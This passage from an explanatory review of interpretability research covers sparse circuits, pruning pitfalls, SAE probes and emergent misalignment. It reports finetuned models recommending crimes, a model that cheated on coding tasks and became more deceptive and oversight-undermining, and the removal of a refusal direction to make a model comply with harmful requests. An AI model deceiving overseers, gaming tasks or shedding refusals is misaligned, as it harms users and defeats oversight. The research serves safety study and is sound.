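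They then looked for the circuits behind 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to close a piece of quoted text with a single or double quotation mark. A *pruning* algorithm learned which neurons and channels to switch off, leaving on as few as possible while the model still did the task well. It replaced the activations of those it switched off with their averages over the training text. When the researchers instead removed only the circuit, the model did much worse on the task. The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of dense models that predicted text equally well.

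The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another identifies its type. When the quotation needs closing, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal.

OpenAI's circuits are far smaller than the 2022 circuit for choosing between two names, which had more than 1,500 attention channels, and they passed a slightly harder test. The 2022 test replaced activations outside the circuit with averages over prompts for the same task. Those averages can still carry information that all the prompts share, such as the fact that a name comes next. OpenAI's test used averages over all the training text, which give the circuit much less help.

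Understanding another circuit allowed the researchers to predict mistakes. This circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the text so far. Suppose the signal is 1 at an open bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the model writes two closing brackets when the average is above 0.15. A nested list with two open brackets in 10 tokens averages 0.2, so the model correctly writes two. If the list is 40 tokens long, the average falls to 0.05 and the model writes only one. Long lists did cause this mistake in the full sparse model, and in dense models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in a comment before a simple list caused the opposite mistake. Gao hopes to get this kind of advance warning from understanding mechanisms, although this example is only a toy problem.

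### The cost, and the link to ordinary models

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Modern chips are fast because they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up the blocks. Gao and colleagues think better software could reduce the extra computation but not eliminate it, and they don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable dense ones. They also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In an informal post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls having to train new models a downside of the method, but accepts this because the method makes the circuits so clean.

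The researchers therefore tried to connect sparse models to ordinary, dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, using *bridges* to translate activations between the two at every layer. They then changed the sparse model's signal for quotation mark type from double to single and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar experiment with colons had a weaker effect.

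These results suggest that the two models represent the same information in corresponding ways. They don't show that the dense model uses the same circuit. The dense model also had only four layers. Gao and colleagues suggest using bridges to study a large model on one narrow but important subject, such as deception, or building interpretable models up to the level of GPT-3.

Other researchers look for circuits directly in ordinary models. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that a model's own neurons can be as sparse a set of features as SAE latents, and traced circuits through them. This avoids training a second network to translate the activations.

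### How pruning can mislead

Pruning can also find a circuit that the original network doesn't use. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained small sparse models on simple stories and confirmed that their circuits were usually smaller than a dense model's. Drori then used pruning to look for a circuit for an absurd task, writing "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman. Pruning found a circuit with about 30 parts that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 parts.

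In another test, the model had to choose the final pronoun in sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The two names in the pruning examples always had opposite genders, so a circuit could get the right answer by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. The full model was right on 81% of sentences where both names had the same gender, so it must have been using the first name. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs produced circuits that did well on the pruning examples. Many of those circuits used only the second name. They were small and readable but would have misled anyone using them to predict the model's behaviour on new sentences.

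This can happen because pruning may remove one of two parts that cancel out. Suppose one part adds 3 to the score of the right answer and another subtracts 3. If the algorithm keeps the first and removes the second, the remaining circuit appears to produce the answer. A commenter suggested having an adversary choose which of the discarded parts to remove. In this example, the adversary would leave the second part in place, and the circuit would fail.

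Drori blames the pruning algorithm rather than sparse training. The results may also exaggerate the problem for OpenAI's circuits, because Drori replaced discarded activations with zeros instead of averages. This made the circuits smaller, but Drori suspects it also made them less faithful. With averages, even the circuit for choosing between "he" and "she" needed about 100 parts.

*Causal scrubbing* is a stricter test with two parts. First, if two values of a neuron mean the same thing under an explanation, researchers should be able to swap them without affecting performance. Second, they should be able to replace any part that is irrelevant under the explanation with its value from a random text, which disturbs the network more than using an average does. Gao and colleagues' circuits pass the first part only on some tasks, and even the second was much harder to pass than replacement with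 averages. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao says that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest measures the field can devise. Gao takes this to mean that researchers will be able to measure progress for a long time, but it also shows how far the field is from its goal.

Methods for ordinary models can also misrepresent how a network works. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* uses a toy network with a known mechanism to examine the type of transcoder that Anthropic used to trace circuits. If the network computes B from A and then C from B, the transcoder may show A leading to B and to C separately. It predicts the same behaviour but hides the step from B to C, which could be what an investigator needs to find.

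### Explaining one task or the whole network

Even a perfectly faithful circuit explains only one task. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses 9 of them, so the circuit doesn't explain what the other 32 do. The channels in the bracket-counting circuit have 283 connections, and parts that Gao and colleagues left out of their simplified account have another 1,217. They spent about a day on each of three circuits, chosen because they looked simple. Someone trying to rule out deception would also have to explain everything outside those circuits.

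Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, took a step towards complete explanation by studying individual weights without first choosing a task. Their automated procedure sets one weight to zero and records where the model's predictions change. A language model then proposes up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters, such as "the current word is 'import' or 'from'".

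To test a rule, the procedure restores the weight only where the rule applies, then only where it doesn't. Suppose removing the weight raises the model's loss by 0.0010. If restoring it where the rule applies undoes 0.0009 of that increase and restoring it everywhere else undoes 0.0001, the rule scores 90%. A weight passes if its best rule reliably averages at least 75% on ten samples of new text. The rule also can't apply to more than half of the text, because otherwise a very broad rule could pass.

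| Network | Nonzero weights that passed |
|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on simple stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model | 0.4% |

This is good evidence that sparse training makes individual weights easier to interpret. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also say that the great majority of the sparse models' parameters have explanations, but they are counting the 98–99% that are zero and do nothing. At least 85% of the nonzero weights failed the test. Some may have failed only because the rules couldn't express ideas such as "this phrase refers to a person". Even a rule that passes describes only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

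### Using AI agents to do the work

Explaining a large network this way would take far more work than people could do, so complete understanding would depend heavily on automation. Software can already find many circuits, but *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for explaining them, reports that people still do most of this work. A review of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), describes agents that choose and run probes, SAEs and circuit-finding methods, but reports that current mechanistic tools don't clearly improve the agents' results.

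It is also hard to tell how good the agents are. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) tested an agent that designs its own experiments, comparing its explanations with those of human experts for six circuit analyses from earlier papers. An agent can do well on such a test by remembering the published answer, so the paper proposes a measure that doesn't need a published answer, based on whether components function similarly. AlgZoo's 432-parameter network would also be a good test, because it has no complete explanation to remember and researchers can check an estimate of the network's accuracy by running it.

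## Where insight into mechanisms improved simple tools

Researchers have many partial explanations of large models but no complete one. Some of the partial explanations are useful even though the tools behind them perform worse than simple methods. Comparing two methods shows whether one should replace the other, but it can miss cases where knowledge of a network's internals improves the simple method, for example by exposing a flaw in a probe's training data. The improved probe then performs better, and people credit the probe rather than the insight. The insight deserves more credit if the improvement was large and researchers couldn't have made it with less effort.

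### Cleaning a probe's training data

In Google DeepMind's test of probes for harmful requests, Smith and colleagues found a flaw in their training data through an SAE latent for question marks. The harmful and harmless prompts came from different public collections, which differed in their use of question marks and in other details, such as whether prompts ended in brackets. A probe trained on the original data might have scored harmful requests too low when users phrased them as questions.

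The team removed the differences before training the probes it compared, so the SAE may have contributed to the dense probe's near-perfect score, even though the dense probe outperformed it. The team says it might never have noticed the differences without the SAE, except by reading through the data. It didn't measure how much removing them helped.

A simpler method could also have found it. Kantamneni and colleagues ran ordinary probes over a large body of general text and read the passages that scored highest. If a probe for harmless requests gives its top scores to unrelated questions, it has probably learned to detect questions instead. Smith and colleagues expect this would have worked for them too. Marks points out that reading a probe's highest-scoring texts is arguably interpretability as well, so the result mostly shifts credit from SAEs to a simpler interpretability tool.

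SAEs may still be convenient for this job. The flaw is in the data, so researchers can look for it with an SAE already trained on a small public model, even if they plan to use the probe on a larger one. They can also check the answer by reading the prompts, whether or not the latent matches anything the model uses.

### The personas behind emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues discovered that finetuning GPT-4o on insecure code made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found the same effect after finetuning on bad advice about topics like health, law and car maintenance. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank.

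The researchers, who work at OpenAI, wanted to know why such narrow training had such broad effects. They compared the model's SAE latents before and after finetuning:

1. They ran both versions on 44 prompts that tend to reveal misalignment, and ranked 2.1 million latents by how much their average activity had risen.
2. They steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 latents.
3. They kept the ten that most strongly produced misaligned answers without making the model incoherent. Subtracting these latents from the misaligned models made them behave better.

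The strongest of the ten latents was active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and the researchers called it the "toxic persona" latent. Several others responded to sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice. This suggests that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and that finetuning on bad advice makes it act more like the characters who would give such advice, who also behave badly in other ways.

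This finding can be used for monitoring. The change in the toxic persona latent perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones that the team examined. The latent also became more active when only 5% of the finetuning data were bad, although the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misaligned answers appeared only when the share of bad data reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. An alarm based on the latent would therefore correctly detect contaminated data at the 5% level, but the model itself may be harmless. A developer who acted on every such alarm would need to know how often the latent also becomes more active after harmless training.

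The latent was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. This model again scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but broader behavioural tests showed that it had become more deceptive and more likely to undermine oversight. Black-box methods could therefore catch the problem if they tested enough kinds of behaviour.

The team's other remedy was retraining. A model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code gave misaligned answers 0.1% of the time after retraining on only 120 examples of secure code. The same number of examples of good health advice reduced the rate to 0.5%. Neither treatment used the latents, so a developer could have tried both without knowing anything about personas. Wang and colleagues caution that other kinds of misalignment may be harder to reverse.

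The persona explanation might also have come from simply reading the models' reasoning. Reasoning models that the team had rewarded for bad answers sometimes wrote that they were playing a "bad boy persona". GPT-4o doesn't write out its reasoning this way, so SAEs helped more there. The researchers say SAEs got them to useful hypotheses faster than simpler methods for finding directions, but they were investigating a behaviour that was already known and easy to reproduce.

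### Preventing the change during training

Preventing a model from becoming misaligned would be better than detecting and reversing the misalignment afterwards. One counterintuitive way to do this is *preventive steering*, in which researchers add a vector for an evil persona to the model's activations during finetuning and stop adding it when training ends.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model's activity along the evil direction is normally 1, and that the bad training data are easiest to imitate when that activity is 5. Ordinary finetuning would change the weights until they produced the extra 4. If the researchers add the 4 themselves during finetuning, imitating the data no longer requires that change to the weights, and the activity returns to 1 when the researchers stop adding it.

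Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared this with several other defences. One was to tell the model during training that it was an evil assistant, which is preventive steering by prompt. Another was to mix in safe examples equal to 5% of the training data. To choose them, the researchers calculated how well models that were already misaligned predicted each safe answer, compared with an aligned model:

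score = (loss of misaligned models − loss of aligned model) / (loss of aligned model + a small constant)

If we ignore the constant, an answer with a loss of 1.5 for the misaligned models and 1.0 for the aligned one scores 0.5, while an answer with losses of 1.1 and 1.0 scores 0.1. The first answer is more useful because a model drifting towards a bad persona would be less likely to produce it. The researchers also left out refusals, which tended to make the model incoherent.

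These are the results for a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, finetuned on bad medical advice:

| Defence | Misaligned answers to general questions | Bad answers to medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8% | 51.7% |
| Evil persona vector | 0.2% | 29.7% |
| Evil prompt | 9.8% | 52.5% |
| Selected safe examples | 1.5% | 52.4% |

The last column measures whether the model still learned what its training data taught. A defence that stops a model from learning to give bad medical advice may also block legitimate training that asks for unusual behaviour. Across four datasets, the vector reduced emergent misalignment by 96.6% on average, and the selected examples reduced it by 94.3%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference between them means little.

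The vector seriously interfered with reinforcement learning. Ordinary training raised another small model's score on maths problems from 66% to 91%. When the vector was added at low strength, the score stayed at 66%, and at higher strength it fell to 38%. Mixing in randomly chosen safe examples did no harm. Kaczér and colleagues conclude that adding selected examples is currently the best defence.

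Understanding personas may have helped even there. The researchers say their selection rule finds examples that a bad persona would predict poorly. But the rule uses only the probabilities that models give to texts, and it would work just as well without any study of personas inside networks.

### Whether a model recognises a name

Language models often output false facts about unfamiliar people and things. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used SAEs to look for a signal that distinguishes familiar names from unfamiliar ones. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

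For each latent, they took the share of unknown names it was active on and subtracted the share of known names it was active on. A latent that is active on 90% of unknown players and 5% of known ones scores 0.85 for players. They chose the latent with the highest minimum score across the four categories, so one that scored 0.6 in every category would be chosen over one that scored 0.85 on players and 0.3 on songs. The chosen latent was active on "20 Angry Men", while its counterpart for known names was active on the real film, "12 Angry Men".

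Latents chosen this way may match a concept only by chance. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs with important parts left random and untrained. Probes on their latents were nearly as accurate as probes on a normal SAE's, with gaps of 0.001 to 0.07, because some of the tens of thousands of latents will match almost any concept. Ferrando and colleagues have better evidence than a match, since their latents also behaved as expected on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, and steering with them changed what the models did.

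When the researchers amplified the latent for unknown names, the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refused to answer almost every question about them. The effect was weaker in larger models. The researchers also found part of the mechanism, which is that certain attention heads that collect facts about a name attend less to it when this latent is amplified. The SAEs had been trained on the base model, before chat training, so chat training had probably reused a signal that was already there.

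This discovery helps explain how models decide whether to answer, but it isn't yet a cure for hallucination. The same steering made the model refuse to answer a question about a famous basketball player. Leaving it always on would replace invented answers with useless refusals. A practical tool would have to intervene only when an answer was likely to be wrong, so the researchers also looked for a latent that could predict errors. The best one they found in an earlier chat model, Gemma 2B, normally activates on phrases saying, for example, that a cause "remains under investigation". Its AUROC for telling wrong answers from right ones was only 0.732.

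Prompting seems to be a poor substitute. When the researchers asked the model whether it was sure it knew a name, its answers leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. A linear probe is a stronger alternative. Ferrando and colleagues cite earlier work in which probes on a name's activations predicted how accurately the model would answer questions about it. Once researchers know the signal exists, they can collect known and unknown names and train an ordinary probe on them. Google DeepMind lists entity recognition among the unexpected things SAEs have helped discover, but recommends building a dataset once researchers know what they want to study.

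### Blocking an unwanted cue

Sometimes developers know which cue a model should ignore but can't easily remove it from the data. In 2025 Casademunt and colleagues proposed *concept-ablation finetuning* for this situation. Researchers use an interpretability tool to find directions that represent the unwanted concept, then remove those directions from the activations throughout finetuning. If *d* is such a direction, with length 1, the activations *h* become

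*h* − (*h* · *d*)*d*.

For example, if *h* is (4, 3) and *d* is (1, 0), the result is (0, 3). The model can't reduce its loss by relying on the first activation, so it has to learn from the second. The researchers stop changing the activations after training, and they never change the data.

One task that Google DeepMind considers worthwhile for interpretability is stopping emergent misalignment without changing the training data. The restriction matters because developers who can change the data have the easier option of adding a few selected examples, which gave Kaczér and colleagues good results. A company that finetunes models for its customers can usually do this.

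*Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (August 2026) applies a similar idea to ClinicalBERT, a language model for medical text. Blocking latents for artefacts (patterns that shouldn't affect the prediction) improved both measures of accuracy compared with ordinary finetuning. Blocking the same number of latents related to mortality made both worse.

The paper concludes that the benefit came from choosing the right concepts, not simply from adding an SAE or blocking part of the model's activity. The comparison supports this, but a third group of randomly chosen latents would have made it more convincing, since removing medically relevant information should hurt anyway. If the artefacts are recognisable pieces of text, the simpler approach of deleting them from the records might work just as well.

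### SHIFT and the gendered words

The best-known example of this approach is *SHIFT*, which Marks and colleagues introduced in 2024 to remove unwanted cues from a classifier, although deleting text turned out to be enough for this. They found the SAE latents that most affected the classifier's decisions, read the texts that activated each one, and switched off those that seemed irrelevant to the task. They could then train the classifier a little more with those latents off.

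One test of SHIFT used short professional biographies. The classifier, a linear probe on a small language model, had to tell nurses from professors. In its training data, gender predicted profession perfectly, so the probe could succeed by detecting gender. In the test data, gender and profession were unrelated, and the probe's accuracy was only 63%. SHIFT raised it to 93%, the same as a probe trained on unbiased data. Unlike that probe, SHIFT needed no biographies of male nurses or female professors.

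*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* describes a series of experiments that made this result look much less impressive. Ten of the 55 latents that SHIFT had switched off came from the *embedding*, the list of numbers that a model assigns to each token before its first layer does any work. These latents can represent individual words, such as "she", but nothing that depends on context. The table gives the accuracy without further training, both overall and for the combination of gender and profession on which the probe did worst:

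| Change | Overall accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off all 55 latents | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| Switch off the 10 embedding latents | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| Switch off the other 45 latents | 84.0% | 58.5% |
| Delete gendered words, probe layer 1 | 93.7% | 89.2% |

The ten embedding latents accounted for most of SHIFT's effect. Deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mr" from the training data, without using an SAE, worked even better. This comparison slightly favours deletion, because SHIFT's probe read layer 4, where deletion achieved only 86.5%, but anyone using deletion could choose the better layer. With a different language model, a probe on the embeddings alone reached 92.7% after the gendered words were deleted, so the task barely required a language model.

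According to a reply to the post, word deletion can indeed match SHIFT on this task, and SHIFT might work only because switching off those latents amounts to deleting words. If so, SHIFT would fail wherever deletion fails. But SHIFT does have one advantage over deletion, since researchers can discover a cue by reading the latents instead of having to know about it beforehand.

Marks puts more weight on a different advantage, which is that SHIFT lets researchers remove an unwanted cue they already know about without labelled examples that separate it from the intended one. He says the success of word deletion makes him less confident that SHIFT will work on harder tasks, but doesn't refute the reason to expect that it will.

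A harder task would involve a cue that isn't tied to particular words. For example, a model that scores answers during training might reward correct answers or ones that flatter the user, and there is no list of flattering words to delete. The critique suggests trying SHIFT on problems like this, such as making a deception probe more reliable. Follow-up studies have had promising results on more complex data than the biographies, but the critique describes their settings as still fairly artificial.

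### How much understanding the gains required

None of these improvements required anything close to a complete explanation. In the study of personas, ten latents out of 2.1 million were enough to suggest a cause, even though nobody knew what most of the others did. Google DeepMind likewise attributes interpretability's successes in general to "highly-incomplete but useful understanding".

Partial understanding was enough because researchers could check each clue another way. They could look for question marks in the prompts, or steer the model and see whether it became malicious. A fuller explanation might be more useful when a model never reveals a motive, because clues about that motive would be much harder to check, but none of these cases tests that possibility.

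Defenders of complete reverse-engineering deserve some credit for the tools. According to Marks, many people were excited about SAEs because they hoped for an exhaustive and highly accurate account of a model's computation. But research can produce useful tools without reaching its goal, and Marks had never relied on that hope. He was content to treat SAEs as a sophisticated way of grouping activations, loosely connected to the model's mechanisms.

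A fuller understanding of the mechanism would still have answered some questions. The toxic persona latent made GPT-4o more likely to recommend crimes but no more likely to get facts wrong, while one of the sarcasm latents caused factual errors. Models finetuned on different bad data misbehaved in different ways, and no single latent reproduced any of those patterns. Wang and colleagues think explaining how the latents interact may require tracing circuits, though their retraining worked without that explanation.

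## Can the bet be tested, and is it worth its price?

The bet is that complete reverse-engineering will catch important failures that simple methods miss, and will be ready in time. Simple methods have won mostly on today's models, while the main argument for complete reverse-engineering is about future ones. A defender can therefore accept every loss without changing their mind. If a probe beats an SAE, for example, they can reply that the task was too easy to need more than a probe. Critics object that nothing anyone can observe now would then count against the bet.

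This objection could mean that no observation could refute the bet, that nobody has yet run the tests that could, or that defenders change the goal whenever a result goes against them.

### Whether any observation could refute it

The claim that researchers will one day fully explain a large model has no deadline, so no number of failures could refute it, though one success would prove it. Adding a date and a standard would make it testable. For example, someone could predict that by 2030 researchers will use a particular model's weights to estimate its rate of some rare failure to within a factor of two.

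Individual explanations can already be tested. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, count an explanation as mechanistic only if evidence could show it to be false. They also require each step of the explanation to match the activations at the corresponding layer, so correct outputs are not enough. Suppose the explanation is that a model adds 27 and 15 by adding the units, carrying one and then adding the tens. If the model never represents the carried one, the explanation is wrong, even though it correctly gives 42.

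The field depends on a conjecture that Ayonrinde and Jaburi call *explanatory optimism*. Its weak form is that people can understand most of what matters for a model's behaviour. This would be false if models relied heavily on *alien concepts*, which people couldn't grasp even with plenty of time and good explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think a convincing case against the weak form should make researchers consider changing direction. But they offer no evidence for the conjecture and leave others to define "most", so nobody can refute it yet. Alien concepts would be less of a problem for ARC, which expects algorithms rather than people to read its explanations.

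The bet is therefore testable in principle if its defenders state it carefully, but it remains largely untested. Nobody has a complete explanation of a model capable of hiding anything, so no experiment has compared such an explanation with a probe or a prompt.

### Whether defenders move the goal

SAEs were never complete reverse-engineering, but many people had hoped they would lead there. Marks thinks those people should change their views substantially. The Google DeepMind team did change its views, giving SAE research a lower priority after its prediction about SAE probes failed.

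Researchers can also move the goal without noticing if they don't specify how precise an explanation must be. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite a maxim that one can interpret a neural network only at a given scale of precision. An explanation that accounts for 80% of an effect may be good enough for steering a model but useless for ruling out deception. If researchers don't say beforehand which purpose they have in mind, they can call the same 80% a success or a promising start.

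Researchers who went from SAEs to transcoders, or to models trained to have simple circuits, may have been learning from their mistakes rather than changing their goal. Even so, each failed tool should make them somewhat less confident that the next one will work.

### The record of disappointments

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott think the record is already bad enough to act on. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), published that May, they describe a series of methods that caused excitement and then disappointed:

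| Method | Early promise | Later problem |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisation | Single neurons in image classifiers seemed to detect things like whiskers | Many neurons respond to several unrelated things |
| Saliency maps | They seemed to highlight the parts of an image behind a decision | The maps barely changed when researchers randomised layers of the network |
| Single neurons in BERT, an early language model | The sentences that most activated a neuron shared a clear pattern | The pattern vanished on another dataset |
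| Circuits in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters | Researchers found neurons involved in a specific task | The work took months, and the explanation held less well when the task's format changed slightly |
| SAEs | They promised a readable breakdown of activations | They lost to a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent |

Hendrycks and Hiscott describe the returns as "roughly nonexistent". Christopher Potts of Stanford disputes this kind of claim in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. He notes that in 2013 researchers used a new interpretability method to find a record-setting image classifier, and that the discovery of *induction heads*, attention heads that continue repeated patterns, led to better designs for another type of language model. These examples refute the claim that the field has produced nothing, but both improved performance rather than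 safety, and neither required a complete explanation of a network.

Some items in the table are also more relevant to the bet than others. A saliency map shows which parts of an input matter, but it can't be used to reverse-engineer a network. The Chinchilla study is more relevant because it looked for a mechanism in a large model, and after months of work it found only part of one.

### The argument from complexity

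Hendrycks and Hiscott also offer a reason to expect more disappointments. Complex systems have many weakly connected parts, and their behaviour is often easier to understand at a higher level. Meteorologists, for example, don't predict the weather by following every molecule, and psychologists don't explain a decision neuron by neuron. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind might take a kilobyte, about a billionth as much. They argue that if such a short explanation were enough, developers could probably have built a much simpler model.

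A defender can answer that people could look up the details as they need them. It is harder to answer the objection that a short explanation, which must omit some details, tends to omit the unusual cases that no simple rule covers, where Hendrycks and Hiscott also expect many of the risks. Suppose an explanation correctly predicts a model's behaviour on 99.9% of inputs, and the model fails dangerously on one input in 10,000. The explanation is wrong about ten inputs in every 10,000, so it could miss every dangerous one. People wanted a complete explanation in order to catch rare failures, so an explanation that omits the exceptions loses its main advantage over a probe.

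Google DeepMind similarly thinks models have some legible structure, which accounts for the main factors in their behaviour, plus a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. It believes interpretability has succeeded on the legible part but made little progress on the rest. It also notes that models increasingly act through tools and over many turns, so the process to be explained is more complicated than a single pass through the network.

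Hendrycks and Hiscott instead recommend *representation engineering*, which Hendrycks helped develop. Researchers using it study patterns of activity across many neurons, then strengthen or suppress those patterns to change the model's behaviour. In practice this is close to probing and steering, so they are in effect recommending investment in the simple white-box methods. They don't want all mechanistic research to stop, but they would cut its resources and plan on the assumption that it will fail.

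### How much a loss should change anyone's mind

Defenders are right that a single loss today means little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone thinks the bet has a 30% chance of being good. If it is good, today's tools are still immature, so they will lose a given comparison with a simple method with probability 0.90. If it is bad, they will lose with probability 0.99. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the ratio of those two probabilities:

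odds after one loss = (0.30 / 0.70) × (0.90 / 0.99) ≈ 0.39

This is a probability of 28%, hardly different from 30%. After ten independent losses, the result is

(0.30 / 0.70) × (0.90 / 0.99)^10 ≈ 0.165

or about 14%. A long enough record can therefore halve someone's confidence even though no single result in it matters much. A member of the team behind the harmful-intent experiment described a change of mind of this kind, caused by several failed tasks, a growing list of flaws in SAEs and successes that felt niche and contrived.

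On the same invented numbers, a win would be far more informative than a loss. A win has a probability of 0.10 if the bet is good and 0.01 if it is bad, so one win multiplies the odds that the bet is good by ten and raises the probability from 30% to 81%. Defenders can reasonably be more excited by a win than discouraged by a loss, but they can't count wins as evidence and dismiss losses as irrelevant. A loss is irrelevant only if it is equally likely whether the bet is good or bad, and in that case a win is also equally likely either way and isn't evidence.

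The main weakness of this calculation is that it assumes the losses are independent. Many of the published losses involve SAEs trained in similar ways. If they all lost because they had learned poor directions, ten losses might provide only as much evidence as two or three independent ones. The methods in Hendrycks and Hiscott's list are more varied, so their failures are closer to independent, though most of them are weaker evidence about complete reverse-engineering.

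A bolder prediction makes each result stronger evidence. Suppose someone had given a loss a probability of 0.40 if the bet was good and 0.90 if it was bad. One loss would then lower the probability that the bet is good from 30% to 16%, almost as far as ten losses did before. Defenders who want their bet to be testable could publish numbers like these before an experiment.

### What a strong baseline takes away

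Some results look like wins only until someone tries a better baseline. When that happens, Marks concludes that the tool deserves less credit, because its task was easier than people thought, and that interpretability as a whole matters less, because fewer tasks need it than people thought.

How much a baseline's success counts against the need for interpretability depends on the baseline. Marks took the strength of semantic search in the hidden-objective game almost entirely as evidence against that need, because semantic search doesn't look inside a model. The success of ordinary probes at finding flaws in training data was mostly evidence for one interpretability tool over another. But he doesn't count a probe as interpretability if researchers use it only as a classifier, so he would treat the SAEs' defeat at detecting harmful requests as a sign that the field is less needed.

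For example, suppose researchers believe that 20 safety tasks require interpretability, because an interpretability tool has worked on each and nobody has found an easier way. Someone then seriously tries simple methods on 5 of them and succeeds on 3, so those 3 no longer count as requiring interpretability. If the 5 were typical, simple methods would probably also work on about 9 of the other 15, which would leave about 8 tasks that require interpretability.

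Present results are therefore evidence about whether simple methods will fail, but the strength of that evidence depends on how closely today's tasks resemble future ones. Marks thinks only about 35% of interpretability's expected value comes from discovering problems that nobody anticipated, and most of the rest from cases where no data can isolate the relevant thought. A baseline's success on a task with thousands of labelled examples is weak evidence that it would succeed in those cases.

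### Results on tasks or measures of understanding

Google DeepMind's team demands that ambitious research be judged by results on tasks because of its own experience. It spent much of 2024 improving SAEs on measures such as reconstruction error. Those measures improved, but the team couldn't say what a lower but nonzero error meant, or how low the error had to be. It learned much more from a few practical tests.

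The tasks don't have to be commercial or even obviously about safety. A researcher who claims to understand something can predict the effect of an intervention and then try it. For instance, some researchers claimed that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses requests. If so, removing that direction should make the model comply with harmful requests, which anyone with access to the weights can check.

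Gao answers in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that strict measures of understanding already exist, even though every present technique scores zero on the strictest. One measure tests explanations of features. If a latent is explained as "active at strength 2 on French text", researchers replace its real values with the ones the explanation implies, do the same for the model's other features, and check whether the model still performs as well. The other measure, causal scrubbing, tests circuits. Gao notes that AI capabilities research has advanced very quickly without an agreed definition of its final goal, because researchers had measures they could improve on.

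Complete understanding currently fails on all of these measures, which answers the charge that it can't fail a test. The measures are less useful for tracking progress, because when two techniques both score zero, researchers have to compare them with weaker measures. Gao admits that this creates an incentive problem, because a more rigorous paper may report a circuit that looks no more impressive than the last one. Gao would solve this by persuading the field to value rigour more.

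A perfect score would show that an explanation is correct, but not that it catches anything a probe would miss. Task results aren't enough either, because a tool can do well on a task without giving anyone a correct explanation. A convincing test would need an explanation that passes strict checks and reveals a known flaw that simple methods have missed.

### Breakthroughs without a plan

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, objected in the comments on Google DeepMind's post that asking for a route to impact, especially within ten years, steers people away from important science. Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, least of all before they had the theories.

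Rohin Shah replied that the vast majority of progress comes from less fundamental work, so people who think such work can succeed should generally favour it. The team concedes that undirected research may produce the most important insights and that some of the field should pursue it. But the team expects that too many researchers will choose it because they enjoy it.

Ngo's examples show that a programme can succeed without a plan for its use. They don't show how often this happens, because people remember Newton and forget the programmes that led nowhere. Nobody could have foreseen the uses of Newton's mechanics, but astronomers could check its predictions about the planets. By the same standard, reverse-engineering could go without showing practical benefits for a while but would still have to make correct predictions about networks.

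### How a task can mislead

A method can also do well on a task without serving the real goal. Google DeepMind describes a lie detector that responds only when a model writes something like "I should lie now". It might get a perfect score on a benchmark full of such admissions and miss every lie by a model that plans more carefully. The team recommends continuing to look for ways in which success on the task could fail to serve the real goal. This helps with problems that someone thinks of, but when the goal concerns future models, nobody can directly measure how well the task reflects it.

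*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* raises a different worry, about which projects survive. Working with a model's internals is slower than using black-box methods, but under the pragmatic approach it has to beat those methods on the same task. The essay predicts that researchers will keep whatever improves the score and gradually stop asking whether they have learned anything. A tool that explained half of a mechanism would perform worse than a prompt, and nobody would find out what explaining the other half could have made possible.

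Internal measures have the same problem because they are also stand-ins for a real goal. Researchers improved SAE reconstruction for years without making SAEs much better as probes. Gao expects to find flaws in the strict measures too and to replace them.

### The price

A bet can be testable and still be a poor use of money. Its expected benefit is roughly

value of success × P(simple methods fail on something important) × P(reverse-engineering matures in time) × P(it works on that failure)

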